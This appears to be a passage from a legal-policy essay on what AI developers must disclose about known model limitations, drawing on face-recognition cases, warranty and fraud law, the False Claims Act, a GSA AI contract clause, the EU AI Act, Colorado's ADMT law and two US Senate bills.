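The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against both a user and a maker of face recognition. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, to settle charges that its stores had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The errors disproportionately affected minority shoppers, according to AI Incident Database's *Facial recognition systems*. One vendor's contract had disclaimed any promise of accuracy, and the FTC faulted Rite Aid for not running its own tests of the system. A year later the software maker IntelliVision settled charges that it had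 claimed, without adequate evidence, that its product was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC was therefore able to act against a vendor over its advertising, without having to show that anyone had been arrested.

### Laws that require disclosure or testing

Washington State's face-recognition law, in force since 2021, gives police buyers information they might not otherwise get. Before buying, an agency must require vendors to disclose complaints of bias. It must also require its vendor to give independent testers a way to measure accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If a valid test finds a material unfair difference, the vendor has 90 days to produce a plan for reducing it. The agency must publish a report on the system's limits and false matches, and tell criminal defendants before trial that it used the technology on them.

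That last duty addresses a problem that no warning to the police can solve. The testing rule also makes it harder for a vendor to avoid learning about its product's failures. But the law asks agencies to explain how they will deal with error rates above 1%. The system in the watchlist example wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people, which is below that threshold, even though more than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong.

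Virginia's 2022 law has a similar gap. It requires police to use algorithms that found at least 98% of the right people in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between groups. This would exclude the 90% system in the example, but if a system found 98% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, two out of three alerts would still be wrong. A better standard would also limit false matches under realistic conditions.

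Other places restrict the police directly. At least 20 jurisdictions, including Boston and San Francisco, have banned police from using face recognition altogether, according to the ACLU of Florida.

### Language models that search and combine records

After software proposes a name, an agency can ask a language model to collect what its files contain about that person. The model might search arrest reports, licence-plate records and social media posts, then write a one-page profile. If it links each record to the right person 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 23% of profiles built from five records would include at least one record belonging to someone else. A developer that reported only the 95% figure would repeat the mistake of quoting a single accuracy score for face recognition.

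The model may also count one mistake as several pieces of evidence. Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, over bank frauds in three counties, and she spent six months in jail. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator named her to the police in one county because of a single face-recognition match. The investigator then told the other two counties that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first investigation. A model summarising all three files might report that three police forces had identified her, when all the suspicion came from one search.

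Leaving out a record can be just as dangerous. The investigator in Dillon's case had asked for a search of licence-plate cameras, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the crime. The complaint alleges that the investigator left this result out of the warrant request. If a profile left out the same result, an officer reading the fluent summary would have no reason to suspect a gap.

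A developer that supplies a model for surveillance should tell the agency how often the model confuses people with similar names, states things the records don't support, and misses evidence that points to innocence. It should measure these errors on realistic files, since good answers to general-knowledge questions reveal little about them. It should also tell officers to open the original records before acting, and warn the agency if the model may collect more about people than the officer asked for, as Anthropic warned the Pentagon.

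TransUnion, a credit bureau, marked thousands of people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched names on a government list. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages under the federal credit-reporting statute because the company had sent the misleading reports to businesses. Another 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the company's files. That statute wouldn't ordinarily cover a police force searching its own records, but the Court's rule about harm applies more widely. Someone whom a model wrongly links to a crime may have no federal claim for damages until the agency shares the profile or acts on it.

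## Can the buyer itself sue over a limitation it was not told about?

Suppose the hospital learns about the dark-image file before the tool harms any patient. It has paid for a triage tool it can't trust at night, and now has to buy lamps, retrain staff or find a replacement. Because it has lost only money, a tort claim for failure to warn is difficult.

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), turbines on supertankers broke down, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court held that they couldn't sue in negligence or strict liability when a product had damaged only itself. It reasoned that businesses can negotiate warranties and pay a price that reflects them. The case arose under maritime law, but most states have a similar "economic loss rule", so the hospital has to rely mainly on contract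 and fraud law. The federal government can also use the False Claims Act.

### A promise that the model suits the job

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on commercial dealings, and every state except Louisiana has adopted its rules on the sale of goods. Under § 2-315, a seller promises that goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose if two things are true when they make the contract:

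1. the seller has reason to know the purpose;
2. the seller has reason to know that the buyer is relying on its skill or judgment to choose or supply something suitable.

The seller needn't say anything about fitness, because the law implies a promise that the product is fit for the buyer's purpose. In *Lewis v. Mobil Oil* (1971), an Arkansas sawmill owner asked a Mobil dealer for the right oil for his hydraulic equipment. Mobil recommended an oil without the additives the equipment needed, and the equipment broke down repeatedly for more than two years. The Eighth Circuit held Mobil to the implied promise, reasoning that the company should have asked if it needed to know more about the machinery.

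The company that sold the hospital its triage tool is in much the same position. It knew what the tool was for, and it could have asked how the hospital lit its wards. It would be liable even though it never saw the developer's file, because a seller can breach this warranty without knowing about the flaw. The warranty therefore protects buyers more than the duty to warn does.

Suing the developer is harder because, in many states, a buyer that has lost only money can't enforce an implied warranty against a company that didn't sell to it directly. The integrator could try to recover its own losses from the developer, but if its engineers compared five models and picked one by name, they may have relied on their own judgment rather than the developer's.

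The army bought directly, but it told the developer only that it wanted "image analysis". The standard clause for federal purchases of commercial products has long included a warranty of fitness "for the particular purpose described in this contract". A contract that described night-time targeting would have given the army a strong claim, but the army gave up most of that protection by keeping its purpose secret.

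### Disclaimers

Section 2-316 lets a seller exclude the fitness warranty in writing if the exclusion is conspicuous, which is why software contracts have paragraphs in capital letters. Words such as "as is" usually exclude it too. A buyer that examined the goods before signing, or refused the seller's demand to examine them, also has no implied warranty against flaws that the examination should have revealed. Contracts often cap damages at the fees paid and exclude knock-on losses such as the cost of retraining staff.

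Sellers can't easily disclaim their factual promises. If the integrator stated in its contract that the tool was 94% accurate on the hospital's own photographs, a general disclaimer elsewhere in the document wouldn't normally cancel that statement.

The Code's sales rules may not apply, because they cover goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit treated software as a good, comparing it to music on a compact disc. That comparison fits a model the buyer downloads better than one that stays on the developer's servers. Courts often treat access over the internet as a service, and a seller of services ordinarily promises only reasonable care. A hospital with any bargaining power should therefore write its accuracy requirements into the contract instead of relying on the Code.

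### Half-truths

Fraud law gives the hospital a better argument. A seller dealing at arm's length usually has no duty to volunteer a product's weaknesses. But under § 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a statement that is true as far as it goes can be fraudulent if the speaker knows leaving something out makes it materially misleading. "94% accurate" fits that description if the person who approved the advertisement knew the model was right on only 70% of dark images and that the customer would use it at night. The hospital would also have to prove that the developer meant it to rely on the figure, that it justifiably did so, and that it lost money as a result.

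The economic loss rule doesn't always block such claims. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), Dana changed the hardness of the metal in the clutches it supplied without telling Robinson, and kept certifying that they met the agreed specification. Nobody was hurt, but Robinson had to spend about $1.5 million replacing clutches. The California Supreme Court allowed the fraud claim because Dana had lied about the parts as well as breaking its contract. In *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), the same court held that a claim for fraudulent concealment can sometimes survive the rule too, if the duty to disclose exists independently of the contract.

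A disclaimer of warranties doesn't generally excuse fraud either. But some states enforce a more specific clause, in which the buyer agrees that it isn't relying on particular statements made outside the contract. New York does, though its courts have refused when only the seller could have known the truth. The hospital could invoke that exception if the dark-image figures existed only in the developer's file, but the developer would reply that the hospital could have run its own test.

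This law gives developers an incentive not to publish accuracy figures. A developer that publishes none is harder to sue for a half-truth than one that publishes an incomplete figure, even though its customers know less.

### Pieces Technologies and later cases

The best-known dispute over what an AI company told hospitals about errors involved a state regulator. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a tool that at least four major Texas hospitals used to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

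In September 2024 Pieces settled without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed either to explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how the company calculates it, or to hire an independent auditor to verify the claim. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including risks to patients. The second promise is close to a contractual duty to warn of unfitness, but it binds only Pieces.

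A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident of it, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe", so hospitals needed the definition as much as the rate.

Paxton relied on the state's consumer-protection statute. That statute bars suits by businesses with assets of $25 million or more, so a large hospital usually can't sue under it. Later enforcement has also come from regulators. In November 2024, the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies, which had sold AI weapons scanners to schools, over allegedly false claims about what the scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, which is probably what a disappointed hospital would want most.

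The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is closer to the dark-image example. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general writing, because its underlying model was trained only on academic text. No court appears to have decided a hospital's own suit against a model developer over an undisclosed weakness.

### The False Claims Act

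Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to deal with fraud by Civil War contractors. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each claim. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. They filed 1,297 new cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

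The act can also protect local buyers when federal money pays for the purchase. For example, it might apply to the developer of a search tool that a police force bought with a federal grant.

The leading case on silence is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Medicaid in Massachusetts, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that several staff who had treated her lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular services and types of staff, without mentioning the missing licences or supervision.

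The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it omits, at least when it makes specific representations about the goods or services and the omission turns them into "misleading half-truths". The omitted fact must also be material, meaning it would tend to affect the decision to pay. The Court called this test "demanding". The government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it material, and if officials keep paying in full despite knowing that a requirement was violated, that is strong evidence that the requirement isn't material.

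A fact can be material even if the contract doesn't mention it. In the Court's example, a supplier of guns that don't shoot couldn't escape liability just because the government forgot to specify that they must. A model that is wrong on 30% of dark images is more useful than those guns, but its error rate would matter a great deal to a buyer that often uses it on dark images and hardly at all to one that rarely does.

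### Body armour that decayed

Toyobo, a Japanese company, made Zylon, a fibre used in bulletproof vests. The Justice Department alleged that from at least 2001 to 2005 Toyobo sold the fibre for vests while knowing that it weakened quickly in ordinary heat and humidity, leaving the vests unfit for use. It also alleged that Toyobo published misleading data that understated the problem.

In June 2003 bullets went through the Zylon vests of two police officers, killing Tony Zeppetella in California and wounding Edward Limbacher in Pennsylvania. The vests' maker, Second Chance Body Armor, recalled some models later that year. According to the government, Toyobo responded with a publicity campaign to persuade other manufacturers to keep selling Zylon vests. In August 2005 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, reported that more than half the used vests it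 had tested couldn't stop the bullets they were supposed to.

Toyobo paid $66 million in March 2018. Aaron Westrick, a former research director at Second Chance who had sued on the government's behalf, received about $5.8 million. Toyobo supplied only the fibre and never billed the government for a vest, so the case is especially relevant to a developer whose model reaches a federal agency as part of another company's product.

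### Earplugs that were too short

Four months later, 3M paid $9.1 million over the Combat Arms earplug. The government alleged that 3M and Aearo, which 3M had bought, knew the earplug was too short to fit some people properly and could loosen without the wearer noticing, but didn't tell the military. Moldex-Metric, a competitor that had brought the case, received about $1.9 million.

Aearo's own tests became central to the litigation. According to the plaintiffs, its laboratory stopped a test in 2000 after eight of the planned ten people because the earplug was protecting them poorly, with a noise reduction rating of about 11. The laboratory then repeated the test with part of the earplug folded back to improve the fit and got a rating of 22, which Aearo used on the label. The military's purchase description didn't mention the earplugs' length, but it required them to be free from defects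 that would impair their serviceability.

Neither company admitted liability, and neither settlement is a ruling on what the act requires. A buyer's claim may also cover little of the harm. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay about $6 billion, more than 600 times what it had paid the government, to settle claims by veterans and others who blamed the earplug for hearing damage.

### What would the same conduct look like for a model?

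| What the government or plaintiffs alleged | A similar act by the developer in the example |
|---|---|
| Toyobo published data that understated how fast Zylon decayed | Advertising 94% to the army while knowing that few of the test images were dark and that the drones would fly at night |
| Toyobo reassured vest makers after a recall | Telling other customers that one hospital's bad results came from its cameras, when the file pointed to the model |
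| Aearo stopped a poor test and used the result of a more favourable one | Brightening the dark images, testing again and reporting only the new score |
| 3M sold earplugs that it knew didn't fit some users | Continuing to bill for the model after learning that it fails in the army's ordinary conditions |

The original example is less clear-cut because the developer didn't know how the army would use the model. If its invoices named only the product and the price, the developer could argue that they contained no specific claim that the omission made misleading. The army would point to the 94% figure, because a lie that wins a contract can make later invoices under it fraudulent.

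The army must also prove what the developer knew. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed, so a developer that honestly thought the 200-picture trial meaningless may not be liable for ignoring it. The developer's engineers might also know about the dark images while its sales staff don't. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010) that a plaintiff can't prove knowledge just by adding together what different employees innocently knew. The army could avoid that problem with an email showing that an engineer told the head of government sales about the images.

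If officials already knew of the limitation, the developer's best defence is that the omission wasn't material. The Pentagon still wanted Claude after Anthropic had told it that the model wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and another developer could cite this as evidence that buyers pay for models despite their limits. But a buyer's continued interest after a general warning about one use doesn't show that officials would have accepted an undisclosed 30% error rate in another.

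Suppose the army paid $10 million in 24 monthly instalments for a model that was worth only $6 million because of its weakness. Its loss would be $4 million, and it could recover three times that, $12 million, plus at least about $340,000 in penalties. If it could show that the model was worthless for its purpose, the $12 million would rise to $30 million. The family of someone killed in a strike would receive none of this money.

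### What federal contracts now require

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government use. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would have licensed the government to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have prohibited the system from refusing a task on the basis of its supplier's "discretionary policies".

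The same draft would have entitled officials to request system cards, known limitations, performance metrics and other information. But its wording was "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a developer could have argued that it didn't have to hand over an internal file. Baker Botts also saw a possible conflict between the draft's limit on refusals and its requirement of truthful answers, because developers often make a model refuse tasks it can't do reliably. A tool that refused to label a photograph because the image was too dark might have met the truthfulness requirement but broken the limit on refusals.

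GSA published a revision in June and invited comments until August 3 in a Federal Register notice. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that the revision removed both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. Under the revision, the government could use a model only for the work described in the contract. That change could help a buyer as well as a developer, because the developer could learn from the description what the model has to be fit for.

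The revision also protected suppliers from having to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer might claim that its test results are a trade secret. That is plausible for the test images and methods, which competitors could copy, but less so for an error rate, which a buyer can use without learning how to build the model.

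GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting commercial terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

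Several of its terms could give an agency information about a model's limits:

| Term in the final clause | Would it reveal the dark-image problem? |
|---|---|
| On request, the contractor provides documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" | Perhaps, if officials ask and the request covers accuracy in different conditions |
| The contractor reports a material change that degrades performance within seven days of identifying it | No, because the weakness was there from the start; yes, if an update made it materially worse |
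| The contractor makes reasonable efforts to give access to a replacement model for 30 days (15 for a minor version) before withdrawing the old one | Only if the agency tests the replacement on dark images |
| The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it | Yes, if it includes dark images |
| The model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Only if the model recognises that a dark image is unreliable evidence |

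The change notice comes closest to a warning. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that it must describe the change, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. He adds that the seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the problem, so an agency may use the worse version for some time before hearing about it. An integrator may know even less. If another company controls a model's retirement, the integrator must pass on that company's notice within five business days, and can promise only its best efforts to provide a replacement for testing.

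The right to run tests is valuable, but it could weaken a later lawsuit by the agency. A developer would argue that an agency with access to the production system didn't justifiably rely on the 94% figure. If the agency finds the problem and keeps paying, it will also have a harder time showing that the problem was material.

Breaking the clause won't automatically violate the False Claims Act. The White House budget office has called compliance with its rules on "unbiased" AI "material to contract eligibility and payment", which Baker Botts reads as an attempt to satisfy *Escobar*. But the Supreme Court said such a label isn't enough. In *Folliard v. Comstor* (2018), which the firm also cites, a federal court found a violation of trade rules immaterial because the government kept buying despite knowing about it.

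None of the terms in the table requires a developer to disclose a known weakness before the agency signs. An agency could add one that does: "The contractor has disclosed every test result known to it that is materially worse than its advertised accuracy, with the conditions in which it occurred." A hospital or police force could use the same term. A developer that signed it while withholding the dark-image file would have made a false statement, which is much easier to sue over than a failure to disclose.

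## What disclosure do statutes require or propose?

A hospital with enough bargaining power can insist on seeing the dark-image figures before it signs a contract. A statute could give every buyer the same information. The EU's AI Act and a new Colorado law require developers to disclose what they know. A new EU directive makes developers liable when a defective product injures someone, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would do much the same. Another Senate bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish enough about their models.

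### Orders to disclose

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a warning of unfitness. The provider of a "high-risk" system must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance on particular groups of people. For example, if poor light could foreseeably reduce a system's accuracy, instructions that gave only a 94% accuracy figure would break the rule.

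The act's list of high-risk systems includes emergency triage and remote facial identification, so it would cover both the hospital's tool and the police force's. But the "provider" is usually the company that sells the finished system under its own name. In the invented example, that is the integrator, which has never seen the developer's file.

The developer has its own duties under Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations in documents for companies that build on it. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence and training data but not its error rates. The developer must explain the model's limitations as well as complete this list, so a regulator should reject a claim of compliance from a developer that filled in every item but left out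 the dark images.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes it easier for integrators to get accuracy figures from a model's developer. The integrator of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information the integrator needs to comply with the act. An integrator can't describe how darkness affects accuracy without the developer's results, so it has a legal reason to ask for them.

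The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the act's list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. Systems sold before the relevant date generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. So a European police force would eventually get its instructions, while a private hospital that bought its tool in early 2027 might never get them. The duties on general-purpose models still apply, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes, so the delay doesn't excuse a developer from providing documents under Article 53.

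Colorado's law is more explicit about unfitness. It covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that uses personal data to help make important decisions about people. From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers about known limitations, including "circumstances in which the covered ADMT should not be used". Developers must also report updates likely to change performance materially. That would include an update that raised a model's overall accuracy but made it worse on dark images.

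Even so, the law would help none of the three customers in the example. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but not policing or war. In health care, the disclosure rules exempt medical devices that the FDA oversees, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). They also exempt most hospitals and the companies that handle patient data for them.

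An employer that buys a tool built on the same model to score video interviews might also benefit. Applicants who record their answers after work may be sitting in dim rooms. If the developer had contracted for that use, it would have to disclose the problem. Byte Back (2026) reports that the state's draft rules extend these duties to developers in the middle of a supply chain, which should help the warning reach the employer.

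Colorado requires developers to disclose only what they know, so the law gives them no reason to look for new problems. The state passed an earlier version in 2024 that would have required reasonable care, but replaced it before it took effect. The new law also drops the earlier version's impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

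Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement, but not if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives buyers and injured people no new right to sue, but it does not change existing product liability claims, and compliance alone is not a defense against them.

Colorado may not be able to enforce the law when it takes effect. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 version in court, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its rules to make that request, and National Law Review reports that the pause lasts until 14 days after the ruling.

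The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists October 26 as the hearing date for the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations wanted stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A view from DC* that, as of November 20, the law was still due to take effect on January 1.

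A federal rule for health software, HTI-1, has required more detailed disclosure. From January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health records had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including its known limitations and the settings in which clinicians shouldn't use it. The rule covers a model like Epic's sepsis predictor, which hospitals got from their records supplier, but not a triage tool that a hospital buys separately. In December 2025 the US health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Hospitals would then have to ask for the information in their contracts.

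### Bans in place of warnings

In some cases a developer can avoid these duties by banning the dangerous use. Under the amended EU act, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes". The provider is exempt from this duty if it clearly prohibited changing its system into a high-risk one. Colorado similarly exempts general chatbots if nobody offers them for important decisions about people and a usage policy forbids that use.

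These exemptions make sense for a company that has never tested its system for medical work and forbids doctors from using it, since making it document a forbidden use would be wasteful. But a developer that already knew about the dark images could also forbid medical use in its usage policy and not disclose the results.

Colorado limits this tactic by withholding the exemption from anyone who markets, configures or contracts for the banned use. The EU exemption has no such condition, but a court could still decide that a provider hadn't "clearly" excluded a use if its sales staff were promoting it. The EU exemption also covers only finished AI systems, so a developer that supplies a model would still have to follow Article 53.

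### Making developers pay

The EU's new Product Liability Directive instead gives injured people a claim for compensation. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet, which settles for the EU the main question in the American chatbot cases. Information doesn't count as a product, so the text of an electronic mushroom guide would still fall outside the directive.

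Liability is strict. If a defective model makes the triage tool defective, the patient can claim from the developer as well as the integrator. A court will consider the product's instructions and warnings when it decides whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so an on-screen notice might not protect a developer from liability if it could have fixed the problem.

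The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective if any of these is true:

- the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence after the court orders it to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

A court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect. Even without these facts, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation because the technology is complex need only show that the defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

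The patient who lost her leg could use the first presumption if the developer refused to produce its dark-image file. She might eventually use the second too, because once Article 13 applies to the triage tool, instructions that leave out a known 30% error rate would probably break a mandatory safety rule. The EU has postponed Article 13, which also delays this help for patients.

A contract can't exclude or limit the developer's liability to the injured person. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. A hospital therefore can't use it to recover the cost of better lamps, nor can a man the police wrongly arrest use it to recover for his lost liberty. The European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but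 withdrew it in 2025.

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create a federal claim against AI developers. It would treat AI systems as products and hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable care over warnings. Its test for a missing warning nearly copies § 2(c) of the Third Restatement. The plaintiff would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product "left the developer's control", which is awkward to apply to a model that never leaves the developer's servers.

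Under the bill, the developer wouldn't have to warn about risks that are obvious to an ordinary user. The bill has no separate defence for selling to an expert, so the triage developer couldn't avoid liability just because the integrator has engineers. But the ordinary user of a military system may be a trained operator, and a court could consider that training when deciding whether a risk is obvious.

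The biggest change would be for people like Angela Lipps, whom police jailed for six months after a false face-recognition match. The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so someone in her position could seek damages from the software company for losing a home or job, even without a physical injury. The hospital would gain less because, although the bill refers to "harm to business", it allows only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers to sue. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived anyone's rights or unreasonably limited a developer's liability.

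Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The trial lawyers' association and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Both represent people who would benefit if more lawsuits succeeded.

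National Law Review raises the objection that the bill would apply to harm that happened before Congress passed it. That would be unfair to a developer that owed damages for a purely financial loss that tort law had never covered. The objection is weaker against the patient's claim, since most states already require sellers to warn about foreseeable physical dangers.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

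Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, used it to serve a client. The developer would have to do four things:

1. publish a model card that describes how it tested the product, how well the product performed, and its intended uses and limitations;
2. publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety;
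3. give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses;
4. update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a material failure.

The bill's immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the Republican who introduced the bill, argues that it would give professionals the information they need to choose their tools. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she says that professionals remain "ultimately responsible" for their advice.

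The RISE Act's approach resembles the learned-intermediary doctrine, but it would protect AI developers more than that doctrine protects drug makers. A patient whose doctor received a good warning can still sue the drug maker over a defective design, but the Act would bar the equivalent claim against an AI developer. A developer could tell clinicians that its model was wrong on 30% of dark images, decline to add an inexpensive brightness check, and owe the patient nothing unless a court found it reckless.

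The bill would also require a model card to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". If no developer tested its models on dark photographs, a card without that test might be good enough, though a court applying ordinary negligence law could decide that the whole industry was careless. The bill's 30-day limit is generous as well. A developer that learned of a dangerous failure could email every direct customer the same day, but even if it told nobody, it would keep its immunity for harm over the next month unless its silence was reckless.

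Under the bill, a learned professional must hold a licence and exercise independent judgment. So a triage nurse who calls patients in whatever order the screen shows might not qualify, just as she might not count as a learned intermediary under the judge-made rules. Police officers don't serve clients in the bill's sense, so the developer of the face-search tool would get no immunity.

The best argument for the RISE Act is that it would make it less legally risky for developers to learn about their products' failures. Ramakrishnan worries that companies avoid studying their products because bad results help plaintiffs. Under the bill, a company that found a failure and disclosed it promptly would be safer from lawsuits by professionals' clients. But the company would have to disclose only known limitations, so it could also qualify for this protection without searching hard for failures.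 If it preferred to keep its specification secret, it could forgo the protection and accept ordinary liability.

This bargain would hurt clients. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for a wrong answer she could have checked against a drug label. But if neither she nor anyone else at the hospital could have caught the error, a badly injured patient might have nobody to sue.

### What silence would cost the developer

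The table shows how three of these regimes would treat the developer if it withheld the dark-image result, assuming the EU's high-risk rules are in force, Congress has passed both bills, and the customers are in a place where the law applies.

| Regime | What the developer should disclose | To whom | What could follow from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model's weakness on dark images, and the figures that the integrators need for their own instructions | The two integrators, which must then inform the hospital and the police force | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the integrator's instructions also omit the weakness, the patient may benefit from a presumption of defect |
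| AI LEAD Act | A reasonable warning about the errors and how to use the model safely | The bill doesn't specify; a careful developer would tell the integrators and make sure that the warning reached users | Damages for the patient, and for a man wrongly arrested if he suffered financial or reputational harm |
| RISE Act | The error rate, as a known limitation | The clinicians who use the tool, and the public through the model card | No penalty, but the developer would lose its immunity and the patient could sue under state law |

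A regulator could fine a developer under the AI Act before anyone is hurt. But it would first have to discover what the developer failed to disclose, which is difficult when the only evidence is in the developer's own file. Lawsuits can force the developer to hand over that file, but usually only after an injury.

### What the military exclusion leaves uncovered

The table doesn't include the army because the EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A European army would therefore have no right to instructions under Article 13. It might still get some information, because Article 53 requires a developer that sells a general-purpose model to civilian businesses to write documents for them.

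The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, not on who the customer is. The act covers a face-search tool used in ordinary police work, but the same tool could fall outside it if an intelligence agency used it only for national security. If the agency lent the tool to detectives investigating burglaries, the act would apply again.

The American measures treat the army differently. Colorado's law doesn't list military decisions among those it covers. The RISE Act would protect the developer when an army surgeon used the model to treat a patient, but not when a drone operator used it to label a van. The sponsors' draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* contains no military exclusion, so the van driver's relatives could try to sue under it.

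The plaintiffs would be bringing a federal claim, and the government-contractor defence in *Boyle* displaces state law, so the developer would need a new argument. It might argue that Congress would have said so if it had meant to let juries examine wartime decisions. A court might well accept that argument, given how reluctant judges have been to hear such cases.

For now, no statute discussed here gives the American army a right to the dark-image figures. The army has to ask for them in its contract, or rely on the developer to disclose them in order to keep the government-contractor defence.

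### Would federal law override the states?

Industry groups often object to rules that differ from state to state. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's draft rules "diverge unnecessarily from analogous federal and state frameworks". Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would be expensive, especially for small companies. But a model's error rate on dark images doesn't change from state to state, so a single federal duty to disclose it would address the complaint and still inform customers.

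The two Senate bills differ in how far they would override state law. The AI LEAD Act would override only state law that conflicts with it, and would let states give people stronger protection. The RISE Act would block state-law claims wherever a developer had qualified for immunity.

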